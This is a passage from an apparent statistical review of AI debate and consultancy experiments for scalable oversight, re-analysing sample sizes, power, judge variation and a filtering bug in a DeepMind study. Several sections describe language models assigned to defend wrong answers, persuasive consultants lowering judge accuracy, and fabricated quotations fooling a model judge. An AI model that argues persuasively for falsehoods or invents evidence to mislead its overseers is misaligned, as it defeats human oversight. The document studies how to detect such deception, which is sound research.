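Only one figure is lower than the overall variance, and only by 0.01. (There is no entry for questions in AI consultancy because no question came up twice.) These figures are decent evidence against strong clustering by story, but they can't rule out moderate clustering. If ρ were 0.1, the variance within stories would be about 0.12 for human debates instead of 0.13, a difference too small to detect with two or three sessions per story.

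The second check is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each condition while allowing judges to differ. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict. It accounts for the two kinds of variation described above by giving each judge a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each condition. The estimate for human consultancy is 0.7 log-odds below that for human debate, with p = 0.0487. This means a typical judge is right 86% of the time in debates and 75% in consultancies.

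Recalculated from the model's estimates, accuracy in debates would be about 79% for a judge one standard deviation below average and about 90% for a judge one standard deviation above. In consultancies the corresponding range is 60% to 86%. Judges seem to differ more when nobody argues the other side, which makes sense if success depends on knowing what to ask. The part of this variation that is specific to consultancy amounts to about 10 points of accuracy, close to the hypothetical case above, where the gap between a judge's two accuracies has a standard deviation of 11 points.

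The gain remains when the analysis accounts for who was judging, which answers the most obvious objection to the raw comparison, but the p-value is only just below 0.05. The model includes no terms for story, question or date, so it does not account for the fact that consultancy was introduced late. Its estimates of how judges vary come from at most 19 people.

Adding the missing terms would be hard with these data. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, explains that a model can separate a unit's particular response to a condition from random error only if the unit has several observations in that condition. Judges have enough sessions for this, but most questions do not, at about 1.5 sessions each.

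Evaluators of AI systems have recently begun to recommend this kind of model, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) do in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, evaluators often fail to say whether they mean accuracy on one particular benchmark or accuracy more generally, and the two require different calculations of uncertainty. For the NYU result, differences between judges hardly matter if the question is how these 19 people compare across the two conditions, but they matter a good deal if it is about judges in general. No calculation can fully answer the broader question, because 12 of the 19 came from one university's debate team and six were running the study.

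### How large a gain the study could detect

If the true accuracies are 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would find a significant difference a little under half the time (46% or 49%, depending on which standard error the test uses). With consultancy at 74%, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is between 14 and 15 points, about 1.5 times the gain the team reported.

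The first of these figures restates the p-value, because a power calculation that treats the estimate as the true effect always returns about 50% when the estimate is right at the significance threshold. The calculation is informative only if a 10-point gain is interesting for some independent reason, such as mattering to a developer choosing between the two methods.

For planning a new experiment, the number of independent sessions needed in each condition is

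n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. For accuracies of 84% and 74%, this gives 257 sessions per condition, or 514 in all. The NYU team had 250 and needed nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. For a gap of half the size, 79% against 74%, the requirement is about 1,125 per condition, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

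Splitting the 250 sessions equally between debates and consultancies would have raised power only to about 50%. Consultancies account for around 70% of the variance in the gain because they were fewer and more variable, so adding consultancies would have helped more than adding debates. Repeating questions helps less than adding new ones. In Miller's worked example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it.

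The number of judges also limits precision. If judges had condition-specific skills with a standard deviation of 8 points, those skills would add a standard error of √(2 × 0.08²/19), or 2.6 points, however many sessions the 19 people completed. Reaching 80% power for a 10-point gap would then take more than 500 sessions per condition instead of 257. For a 5-point gap, no number of sessions with these 19 judges would be enough. A team with money for more data should spend some of it on recruiting new judges.

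Small samples are also common in related research. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reviewed experiments on language processing and concluded that the most common design for human rating studies has too little power to detect small differences between models. Debate sessions take much more of people's time than ratings, because each one occupies two or three people over several rounds, so researchers are more tempted to stop collecting data early.

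### Why significant results from small studies run high

Besides missing real effects, a study with low power tends to overestimate the effects it does find significant. With a standard error of 5.35 points, an estimate has to reach about 10.5 points before its 95% interval excludes zero. If the true gain from debate were 5 points, a study of this size could report a significant gain only by overestimating it by a factor of two or more. An accurate estimate of 5 points would count as a null result.

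Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, turned this into a method. The analyst assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the study many times, and keeps only the repetitions that reach significance. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of those estimates divided by the true effect. The analyst also calculates how often a significant estimate would point in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin put the ratio at 1.12 when power is 80%, and found that it becomes a problem when power drops below 50%. The method gives these recalculated values for the NYU sample.

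| Supposed true gain | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | 13 points | 2.7 |
| 10 points | 46% | 15 points | 1.5 |
| 15 points | 80% | 17 points | 1.1 |

The direction of the result is fairly reliable. Even with a true gain of 5 points, only about 1% of significant results would favour consultancy. The size is less reliable, and depends on which row of the table is closest to the truth.

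Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect should come from outside the study, since a statistically significant estimate is likely to be too big. Their example is a survey in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference of 8 points. But previous research on sex ratios had found differences on the order of 1 point, and Gelman and Carlin expected the true difference to be well under that. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

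Debate researchers had much less prior evidence in 2023. The only close precedents were the two 2022 experiments with shorter debates, which found no significant benefit. Those experiments suggest that the true gain might be modest. They also show that null results on debate get published, so selective publication exaggerates effects less here than in fields where only successes appear.

Critics of the method include Gelman, one of its inventors. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) wrote that "I would not typically use these tools directly myself", because they still sort results by statistical significance, which Gelman would rather abandon. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the 2014 paper had firmly recommended the calculations to others.

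The objection is partly valid for the NYU result. The exaggeration ratio is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the experiment, so it can't correct a particular estimate. The team's 10.5 points is close to the smallest significant gain the design could have produced and is below the average in every row of the table. Dividing it by 1.5 or 2.7 would therefore make no sense. The interval from 0 to 21 points already includes the possibility that the true gain is smaller than the estimate.

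The table is most useful for planning the next experiment. A team that plans for the reported 10-point gain needs 257 sessions per condition for 80% power. If the true gain is 5 points, that sample gives about 27% power, and the team will probably report that the debate result failed to replicate.

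## One debate score, several comparisons (Khan and colleagues, 2024)

The two 2022 experiments before the NYU study found no benefit from debate, but their comparison condition was harder to beat than a lone consultant. In that condition, judges read no arguments but could look at the story and a set of well-chosen quotations. Khan and colleagues later reported gains of 10 to 28 points on the same kind of question. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared debate with.

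### Judges who could already see the evidence

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story and both writers' quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

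The table groups the questions by how the team selected the wrong answer for each one. Hurried readers had often chosen that answer by mistake, careful readers had named it the best distractor, or both.

| Source of the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
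| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5. Compared with the story alone, the full debate material raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points. If Parrish and colleagues had left out the condition with quotations but no arguments, they could have reported a small gain from debate.

They suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The team tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 most accurate, who had five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds and could abstain. The baseline was again judges who saw the story and the quotations.

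After the counter-arguments, judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw no arguments. Excluding abstentions, the recalculated accuracy was 78% with arguments and 81% without. When the pay scheme rewarded abstaining more strongly, accuracy was 83% both with and without arguments. The analysis found no significant effect of the arguments on accuracy, but its degrees of freedom imply that it covered only 13 judges, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

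Both experiments tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant evidence. Neither included a consultant or a judge with no access to the story, the two comparisons that Khan and colleagues used.

### Direct answering or consultancy

In the 2024 experiment, judges never saw the story. In the main results, the experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, strengthened by a method called best-of-16. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second copy without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Both people and models judged the debates and consultancies. The two columns on the right are calculated by subtraction.

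| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over direct answering | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 28 points | 10 points |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 28 points | 22 points |

Debate helped people and models equally when compared with direct answering, but it helped models more than twice as much as people when compared with consultancy. The debate scores are the same in both comparisons. The results differ because a single consultant who was wrong half the time raised human accuracy by 18 points over direct answering, but model accuracy by only 6.

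The abstract compares debate with direct answering and omits consultancy. Quanta Magazine compared the models' 76% with 54% in "debate-free tests", which is the consultancy figure. The model judge's gain from debate is therefore 28 points in the abstract and 22 in the magazine. Neither figure covers human judges, whose gain over consultancy was 10 points.

When the judge cannot see the text, direct answering is close to guessing by design, and strict question filtering lowers its accuracy further. Khan and colleagues kept only questions from the HARD subset that every untimed reader had answered correctly. The HARD subset already excludes questions whose answers are easy to guess, and requiring every untimed reader to be right leaves room for a high debate score. Any expert who supplies genuine quotations should improve on the direct-answering baseline, so the 28-point gain mostly measures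 the value of learning something about the story. On tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, their debates usually gave lower accuracy than a model answering alone.

The gain over consultancy better isolates the effect of debate, since judges in both conditions receive an expert's evidence and debate adds an opponent. But the gain depends on consultants arguing for the correct answer half the time, as the formula C(q) showed for the NYU result.

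*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* found the same pattern in a small rerun. Fleming used the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-16 selection. The judge was right on 16 questions when answering directly and 33 after a debate, a gain of 42.5 points. With a consultant, it was right on 39 of 40 when the consultant defended the right answer and 13 of 40 when the consultant defended the wrong one. That averages 65% (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, which doesn't match the counts), so debate's gain over consultancy was 17.5 points. The judge accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers the consultant defended, which helps explain why consultancy improves model judges' accuracy so little.

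### The sample behind the human gain

Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions for human judges, split them into sets of 153 and 47, and ran the final test on the 47. Each of 21 judges was to answer every question once, in one of four formats. Debate and consultancy each had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could question the experts between rounds.

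The test produced 953 judgments, or about 238 per format, with four to eight per question in each format. Judges were wrong 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. These figures imply roughly equal numbers of debates and consultancies, about 477 of each. Assuming that split, the recalculated intervals for the 10-point gain are as follows.

| What varies besides chance | Standard error | 95% interval |
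|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all judgments independent) | 2.4 points | 5 to 15 points |
| Judges' skill at each condition (standard deviation 8 points) | 3.4 points | 3 to 17 points |
| The same, plus how well each question suits each condition (10 points) | 3.9 points | 2 to 18 points |

The standard deviations in the last two rows are assumptions, the first of which was also used earlier for the NYU judges. Differences in judges' skill and question difficulty mostly cancel, because every judge and every question contributed about equally to each format. The NYU study lacked this balance because it started consultancy late, and its interval of 0 to 21 points is wider than any in the table. The 2024 result is therefore stronger evidence that human judges do better with debate than with a consultant who is wrong half the time.

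In the NYU results, debate had shown no advantage when GPT-4 supplied the arguments. Khan and colleagues found a gain with AI experts, using a newer model and a method for selecting its most persuasive arguments.

Khan and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the static comparison and p = 0.048 for the interactive one. If the tests treated judgments as independent, those values correspond to gains of about 11 or 12 points in the static comparison and 6 or 7 in the interactive one. Human accuracy was identical in the two versions of debate, so the difference between the gains must come from consultancy. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge only read the answers. Judges who asked their own questions seem to have done better. The interactive version is closer to the NYU design, and its gain is smaller and less certain.

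The 28-point human gain has a weaker basis because the 60% for direct answering comes from a separate experiment, run three weeks after the main test began, with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. Each question received about 20 judgments from people who all saw only the same two answers. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error on the 60% would be about 4.6 points instead of the 2.2 from the simple formula. That error is far too small to account for a 28-point gain, but the gain's exact size depends partly on whether the 24 questions were as easy to guess as the 47 in the main test.

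For model judges, the number of questions is unclear. An appendix connects the main comparison to the small set of 47 questions used with human judges. But the exact accuracies, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% for a model that had read the story, match whole numbers of verdicts out of 800 (605 and 740) and none out of 94, which would be two verdicts per question on the small set. This suggests that the comparison used the larger set of 400 questions, each judged in both answer orders. Counting each question once, the 22-point gain over consultancy has an interval of about 16 to 28 points with 400 questions and 3 to 41 with 47. Khan and colleagues confirmed on the 400 questions that debate beat consultancy for every model they used as a judge.

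### Choices that could have moved the gain

Before the final human test, the team spent five weeks running seven smaller experiments, changing the models, instructions and word limits between them. There is little sign that they picked the best of the eight results, since the final test used new questions, accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and debate scored higher in every experiment that included both conditions. The experiments shared a pool of judges, so they are not independent replications.

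Model judges favour longer arguments. Debaters who aimed for 200 or 300 words instead of 100 persuaded the judge more often, even though their arguments were not clearly better. Human workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues showed a weaker preference for length, choosing an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument.

Like the NYU team, Khan and colleagues gave consultants twice the word limit of debaters, 300 words per turn against 150, which caps both kinds of transcript at 900 words over three rounds. The right answer gets up to 450 words of support in every debate, and either up to 900 or none in a consultancy, which also averages 450. They introduced this rule in the sixth preliminary experiment to check whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer, and found that debate still won.

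The number of rounds may matter more. In sessions of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, while their accuracy in consultancy improved as the questioning went on. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds so that debaters could criticize each other and reply. Longer sessions would probably have reduced the accuracy model judges gained from debate over consultancy.

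Taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised debate accuracy by 4 percentage points and lowered consultancy accuracy by up to half a point. Voting removes errors that vary between readings, but it can't correct a judge that a persuasive consultant misleads every time. Among human judges, majority voting raised accuracy in every format, to as much as 98% in static debates.

**Quotations.** Software marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, an expert defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. With the first version of the instructions, the model judge gave fake quotations as much weight as real ones.

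Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations mainly helped the expert defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept both in the main experiment because that is more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

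This agrees with the 2022 results, in which the arguments also added nothing to the quotations. If quotations alone were the comparison condition, debate's gain for the model judge would be negative. The quotations in this test still came from two opposing experts, each looking for passages that would help one side, so the benefit of debate may come from having an opponent choose evidence rather than from the exchange of arguments. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the test with human judges, but 81% of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the mistaken verdicts in debates.

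**Answer order.** Suppose a model judge finds the right answer to 70% of questions regardless of the order in which the answers appear, and always picks the first answer on the rest. It would score 100% if the right answer always came first and 70% if it always came second. Judging every transcript in both orders gives 85%. This removes the advantage of a lucky ordering, but position bias still affects the score, and its strength varies with the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, showed the strongest position bias in every condition. The experimenters randomized the order for human judges, who can't judge the same transcript twice with a fresh mind.

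Khan and colleagues started with 30 human judges and kept 21. The judges spent a week practising on easier questions with feedback, then a week answering 24 hard questions without it. The team dropped the quarter who agreed least with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations it rated as low quality. The team didn't use the correct answers to select judges, but found afterwards that ranking judges by agreement was nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy.

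Filtering out weaker judges probably shrank the human gain from debate over consultancy and enlarged the gain over direct answering. In the recalculated estimates for the NYU judges, a judge one standard deviation below average gained 19 points from debate over consultancy, while a judge one standard deviation above gained only 4. Direct answering gives a careful reader almost nothing to work with, so filtering would raise the debate score more than the 60% baseline. With all 30 recruits, the two gains might have been closer together than 28 and 10 points.

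### Do persuasive consultants make judges less accurate?

The title of the 2024 paper refers to a separate finding about persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from several language models. They had the debaters compete against each other on 291 questions and gave each an Elo rating, a measure used in chess that rises with each win, and rises more when the opponent is strong. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged all the debates and was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

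When two equally persuasive debaters meet, their skill largely cancels out, leaving the advantage of having the right answer. That advantage grew with the debaters' ratings. A smaller experiment with human judges partly supports this. Judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, but results for those two were very similar even though their ratings were far apart. This suggests that models and people may be persuaded by different things.

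Consultancy went the other way, with accuracy falling as consultants became more persuasive. Here persuasiveness means the consultant's win rate, the share of sessions in which the judge accepts its answer. With a and b as before (the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and when it is wrong) and an even split,

win rate = (a + 1 − b)/2 and accuracy = (a + b)/2.

A more persuasive consultant raises a, the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer, and lowers b, the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends a wrong one. Overall accuracy falls when b drops by more than a rises. Khan and colleagues think this happens because training on human ratings has already made models good at defending right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness improves their defense of wrong answers more. In Fleming's rerun, a was 97.5% and b was 32.5%, so more persuasion could raise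 a by at most 2.5 points but lower b by up to 32.5. In the main experiment, the model judge's accuracy was 54%, which means it accepted right answers only 8 points more often than wrong ones.

The figure that shows this decline plots accuracy against win rate, with a straight line through the consultants. According to its caption, Khan and colleagues fitted the line with an extra data point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate where p was below 0.05. No consultant produced that result, but the point isn't arbitrary, because a judge who accepts every answer is right exactly half the time when correct and incorrect answers are evenly split.

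The point still affects the slope, and strongly, because it is at the far edge of the plot. If n consultants have an average win rate x̄ and their own line has slope s, then adding a point at win rate x₀ changes the slope to

s + kde/(S + kd²),

where d = x₀ − x̄, e is the height of the new point above the old line (negative if it is below), S is the sum of the squared deviations of the win rates from x̄, and k = n/(n + 1). The line becomes steeper downward whenever the consultants' own line would have reached a 100% win rate at more than 50% accuracy.

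For example, suppose five invented consultants have win rates of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and judge accuracies of 60%, 59%, 60%, 58% and 58%. A line fitted to these five falls by 1 point of accuracy for every 10 points of win rate. With the extra data point included, it falls by 2.5 points. If all five had an accuracy of 59%, so that persuasiveness made no difference, the line fitted with the extra data point would still fall by about 2.3 points.

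The evidence for a decline may not depend on the added point. If Khan and colleagues calculated p from the real consultants and added the point only to draw the line, only the steepness of the trend is in doubt. They also found a decline when they plotted accuracy against the number of candidate arguments, which needs no extra point. But a prediction from the drawn slope of how far accuracy would fall with a somewhat more persuasive consultant relies partly on a point that is true by definition.

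Judge accuracy also may not follow a straight line between the real consultants and that endpoint. A consultant with a 100% win rate always gives 50% accuracy, but one with an 80% win rate could give anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on which answers the judge rejects. The trend can also differ by format. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judge accuracy in one-turn sessions was slightly higher with stronger consultants, though the relationship was not statistically significant.

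## Assigned or chosen positions (Google DeepMind, 2024)

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which answer each expert would defend. An obvious objection to consultancy is that nobody would use an adviser told to lie half the time. Roger (2024) suggested in *Open consultancy* letting the consultant choose its own answer.

A few months later, a team at Google DeepMind compared assigned and chosen positions on nine tasks. With assigned positions, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. With chosen positions, judges were on average at least as accurate with a single consultant as with debate, and debate gave higher accuracy only on questions where the expert had chosen the wrong answer. The second finding is based on fewer than 200 questions.

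### Letting the consultant choose

Roger treats consultancy as a way to train an expert that may be deceptive. In ordinary consultancy, the expert's reward is the judge's estimate of how likely the assigned answer is to be right. In open consultancy, the expert picks the answer and is rewarded the same way. After training, the user takes the answer the expert picks and doesn't need the judge.

This could work even if the expert wants to mislead, provided that correct answers are easier to defend. An expert that knows how convincing the best case for each answer would be gets more reward by defending the more convincing one, so training pushes it toward the correct answer whenever that answer has the more convincing case. If the two cases are equally convincing, the expert can pick the wrong answer every time without losing reward, whereas a randomly assigned consultant would at least defend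 the correct answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

Roger also describes a situation in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose c varies around a small positive value ε and w around −ε, both with a much larger standard deviation σ. A debate judge compares one case for each answer, so luck decides most debates. If ε is a tenth of σ, the right answer wins only about 56% of the time, by this report's calculation. But arguments for the correct answer are more convincing on average, so an expert who can't predict the luck does best by always defending it, and open consultancy would then be right every time.

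The example assumes that hearing the two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is. Akbir Khan, lead author on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, objected to this in a comment under Roger's post. Khan could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to compare them. Khan thinks much of debate's benefit comes from that comparison. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable AIs, but thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

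An expert that chooses its own answer can also work through the problem before committing to one. An expert assigned an answer has little reason to show a long calculation that may support the other side. Roger estimated a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

Roger argues for open consultancy as the new baseline mostly on practical grounds. It is simpler than debate, so researchers who propose debate should check that debate does better. It is also close to what developers already do in RLHF, where a model chooses what to say and earns a reward when the rater finds it convincing.

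### What the even split was for

Michael, who led the NYU study, replied under the same post that the 50/50 consultant was designed to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each method, and was never meant for practical use. If the model were already right 90% of the time, one method would have little room to do better than another, and a real difference would be harder to detect.

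Michael also pointed out that debaters, like consultants, can choose which answer to defend. A model trained through debate should learn to pick the answer most likely to win, then defend it against the next most likely answer. The judge could also see the predicted chances of winning. Experiments should therefore compare open consultancy with this open form of debate, and assigned consultancy with assigned debate.

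Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. For someone asking how best to use an expert they don't trust, the more relevant comparison is with the best available alternative. A paper can report both comparisons if it states which question each one answers.

Michael also expected that judges in open formats might stop paying attention once the model seemed trustworthy. One remedy would be to concentrate supervision on cases where the model is likely to be wrong, which would move the odds of it being right back toward 50/50.

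### Nine tasks with assigned positions

Kenton and colleagues ran the DeepMind experiment entirely with language models. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the consultants and debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, roughly from weakest to strongest, with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 about equal. Each task had 128 questions, each with two possible answers.

| Task type | Datasets | Questions |
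|---|---|---|
| Hidden-text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation as the hidden text | 384 |
| Closed (judge and experts see the same material) | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (word problems solved in code); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); GPQA | 640 |
| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | 128 |

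Kenton and colleagues chose the wrong answer at random for most of the multiple-choice datasets, but for QuALITY they sampled from the 400 two-answer questions that Khan and colleagues had prepared using the best distractor. This makes the two papers' results on QuALITY easier to compare than if those wrong answers had also been random.

With assigned positions, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three task types. The evidence is weakest for images. The main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the alternatives there, but an appendix reports that the p-value for the difference between debate and consultancy was not low.

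Debate had two advantages in this comparison. Debaters and consultants each had a limit of 150 words per turn, so over three rounds a debate judge could read 900 words from the experts and a consultancy judge only 450. The earlier studies had doubled the consultant's limit. Debaters also submitted the most persuasive of four candidate arguments, a step that the paper describes only for debate. These differences probably matter little, because cutting the sessions from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and debates without the selection step were about as accurate.

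Kenton and colleagues call consultancy "a weak baseline to beat" because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering is a stronger baseline on closed tasks, where the judge has the same material as the experts. The table compares debate with direct answering.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
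| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). On hidden-text tasks, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text itself. Debate therefore gave judges some of the missing information, but their accuracy stayed below the expert ceiling.

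Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, and conclude that debate gives a small benefit or none on closed tasks. They set Gemini Pro 1.5 aside because it was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger expert to learn from. That reason doesn't depend on the results. They set Gemma 7B aside as too weak to learn much from a debate. This is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is that debate didn't help.

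Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 debates from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. Better debaters would not fix most of these mistakes. They suggest training the judges, since models are trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates.

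In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 one-turn debates among five debaters of different strengths and fitted Elo ratings, on a scale where a 500-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Verdicts were slightly more accurate with stronger debaters on hidden-text tasks, and the difference was smaller on closed tasks. Khan and colleagues had found a stronger relationship, but only on QuALITY.

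### How the permutation tests work

The p-values above come from paired permutation tests, which don't use the normal-curve formula applied to the NYU result. Each question has one score for the judge answering alone and one for the same judge after a debate. If debate made no difference, the two scores would be interchangeable. The test therefore swaps each question's scores with probability one half, then recalculates the average difference. Kenton and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each comparison. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

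The result depends only on questions whose score differed between the two conditions, because the others have no effect on the shuffled differences. If debate changed GPT-3.5's verdict on a quarter of the 640 closed questions, or 160, it would have to correct about 93 verdicts and turn about 67 right ones wrong to give a p-value near 0.037. That would be a gain of roughly 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 8.

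With the same number of changed verdicts, p = 0.1 would correspond to a difference of about 3 points. If debate also did better with Gemini Pro 1.0, the two judges could have gained almost the same amount, even though only one result counts as significant. The one-quarter share of changed verdicts is an assumption, but the comparison between the judges holds for any share, as long as it is the same for both. The GPT-3.5 result is also one of four tests of debate against direct answering on closed tasks, and dividing the 0.05 threshold by four would require p below 0.0125.

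The test uses a separate coin toss for each question, so it treats questions as independent, but two QuALITY questions about the same story may not be.

### Pooling tasks into one interval

Kenton and colleagues pooled all tasks of the same type to calculate the confidence intervals in the main results. Most questions appeared twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and they first averaged the two scores, which avoids counting one question as two independent observations. They then assumed that the averages were independent draws from a single population and approximately normal.

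Whether that is reasonable depends on what the interval describes. If it describes accuracy on only these five closed tasks, pooling makes the interval slightly too wide by counting fixed differences between the tasks as random variation. For example, if a judge scored 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% on the five tasks, the pooled standard error would be about 5% too large.

If the interval is meant to apply to closed tasks in general, pooling makes it too narrow, because the sample is then five tasks with 128 questions each. Even with an intraclass correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 127 × 0.02 = 3.54, so the 640 questions provide about as much information as 181 independent ones. Adding a sixth task would help more than adding another 128 questions from the existing five. There is only one image task, so the data can't show how much results would vary between image tasks.

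Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to language models to compare many judges and settings, but all the calls drew on the same 1,152 questions.

### Open sessions from old transcripts

Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions for the open conditions. Every question had two consultancies, one for each answer. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 the question directly, including the text if the task normally hid it from the judge, and treated its reply as the answer it would have chosen. They kept the consultancy that defended this answer and left out the other one.

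For open debate, the researchers kept every session and labelled the debater defending the model's own answer as the protagonist. Open debate therefore consists of the same debates as assigned debate, so its overall accuracy is practically the same. The label only lets us split the results by whether the protagonist was right.

Filtering takes little compute and keeps the arguments and verdicts the same when comparing assigned and open consultancy. However, it doesn't capture several effects of letting the expert actually choose.

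The judge wasn't told about the choice. Its instructions described a consultant who might be arguing for the correct or the incorrect answer. A judge told that the consultant had picked its own answer and was usually right would probably defer to it more. In a debate, a judge told which side was the protagonist could also use that as evidence.

The consultant also didn't know that the answer it was assigned to defend was its own choice. It could not build its case from the reasoning that had led it to that answer, and Roger regards being able to do so as one of the main benefits of choosing. It had also made its choice in response to a direct question, not through training to be convincing. The experiment therefore shows how judges respond to a model defending what it would normally answer, but it does not test Roger's prediction that rewarding persuasion would lead the model to defend the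 truth.

Among the wrong answers, the filter also selects harder questions. Judges were about equally accurate in open and assigned consultancy when the consultant defended a correct answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Both conditions use arguments and verdicts from the same sessions, so the drop can't come from a more persuasive consultant. Apart from chance, only the selection of questions can explain it. This supports the earlier caution about changing the consultant's reliability in the formula for overall accuracy while holding the judge's two accuracy rates fixed.

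### A mistake in the filter

The first version of the open-consultancy results was wrong. Kenton and colleagues released the paper on 5 July 2024 and posted a summary on the Alignment Forum three days later. Roger commented there that the weaker judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. The comment led the team to check the filtering code, and they found that it had selected sessions by the judge's direct answer instead of the consultant's.

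The mistake meant that a weak judge was usually reading arguments for the answer it would have given anyway, so the consultant's supposed choice was only as reliable as the judge. The mistake should not have affected the results with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, because the consultant was the same model.

After the correction, weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly that of Gemini Pro 1.5 answering directly. Protagonists in open debate won slightly more often, and debate accuracy didn't change. The team revised the charts on 11 July and the paper on 12 July. Because the correction made open consultancy much more competitive with debate, anyone citing these results should use the 12 July version or the later conference paper. According to the conference version's checklist, the team did not release its code, so outside readers could notice the odd pattern but could not find its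 cause.

### Why the average and the wrong choices disagree

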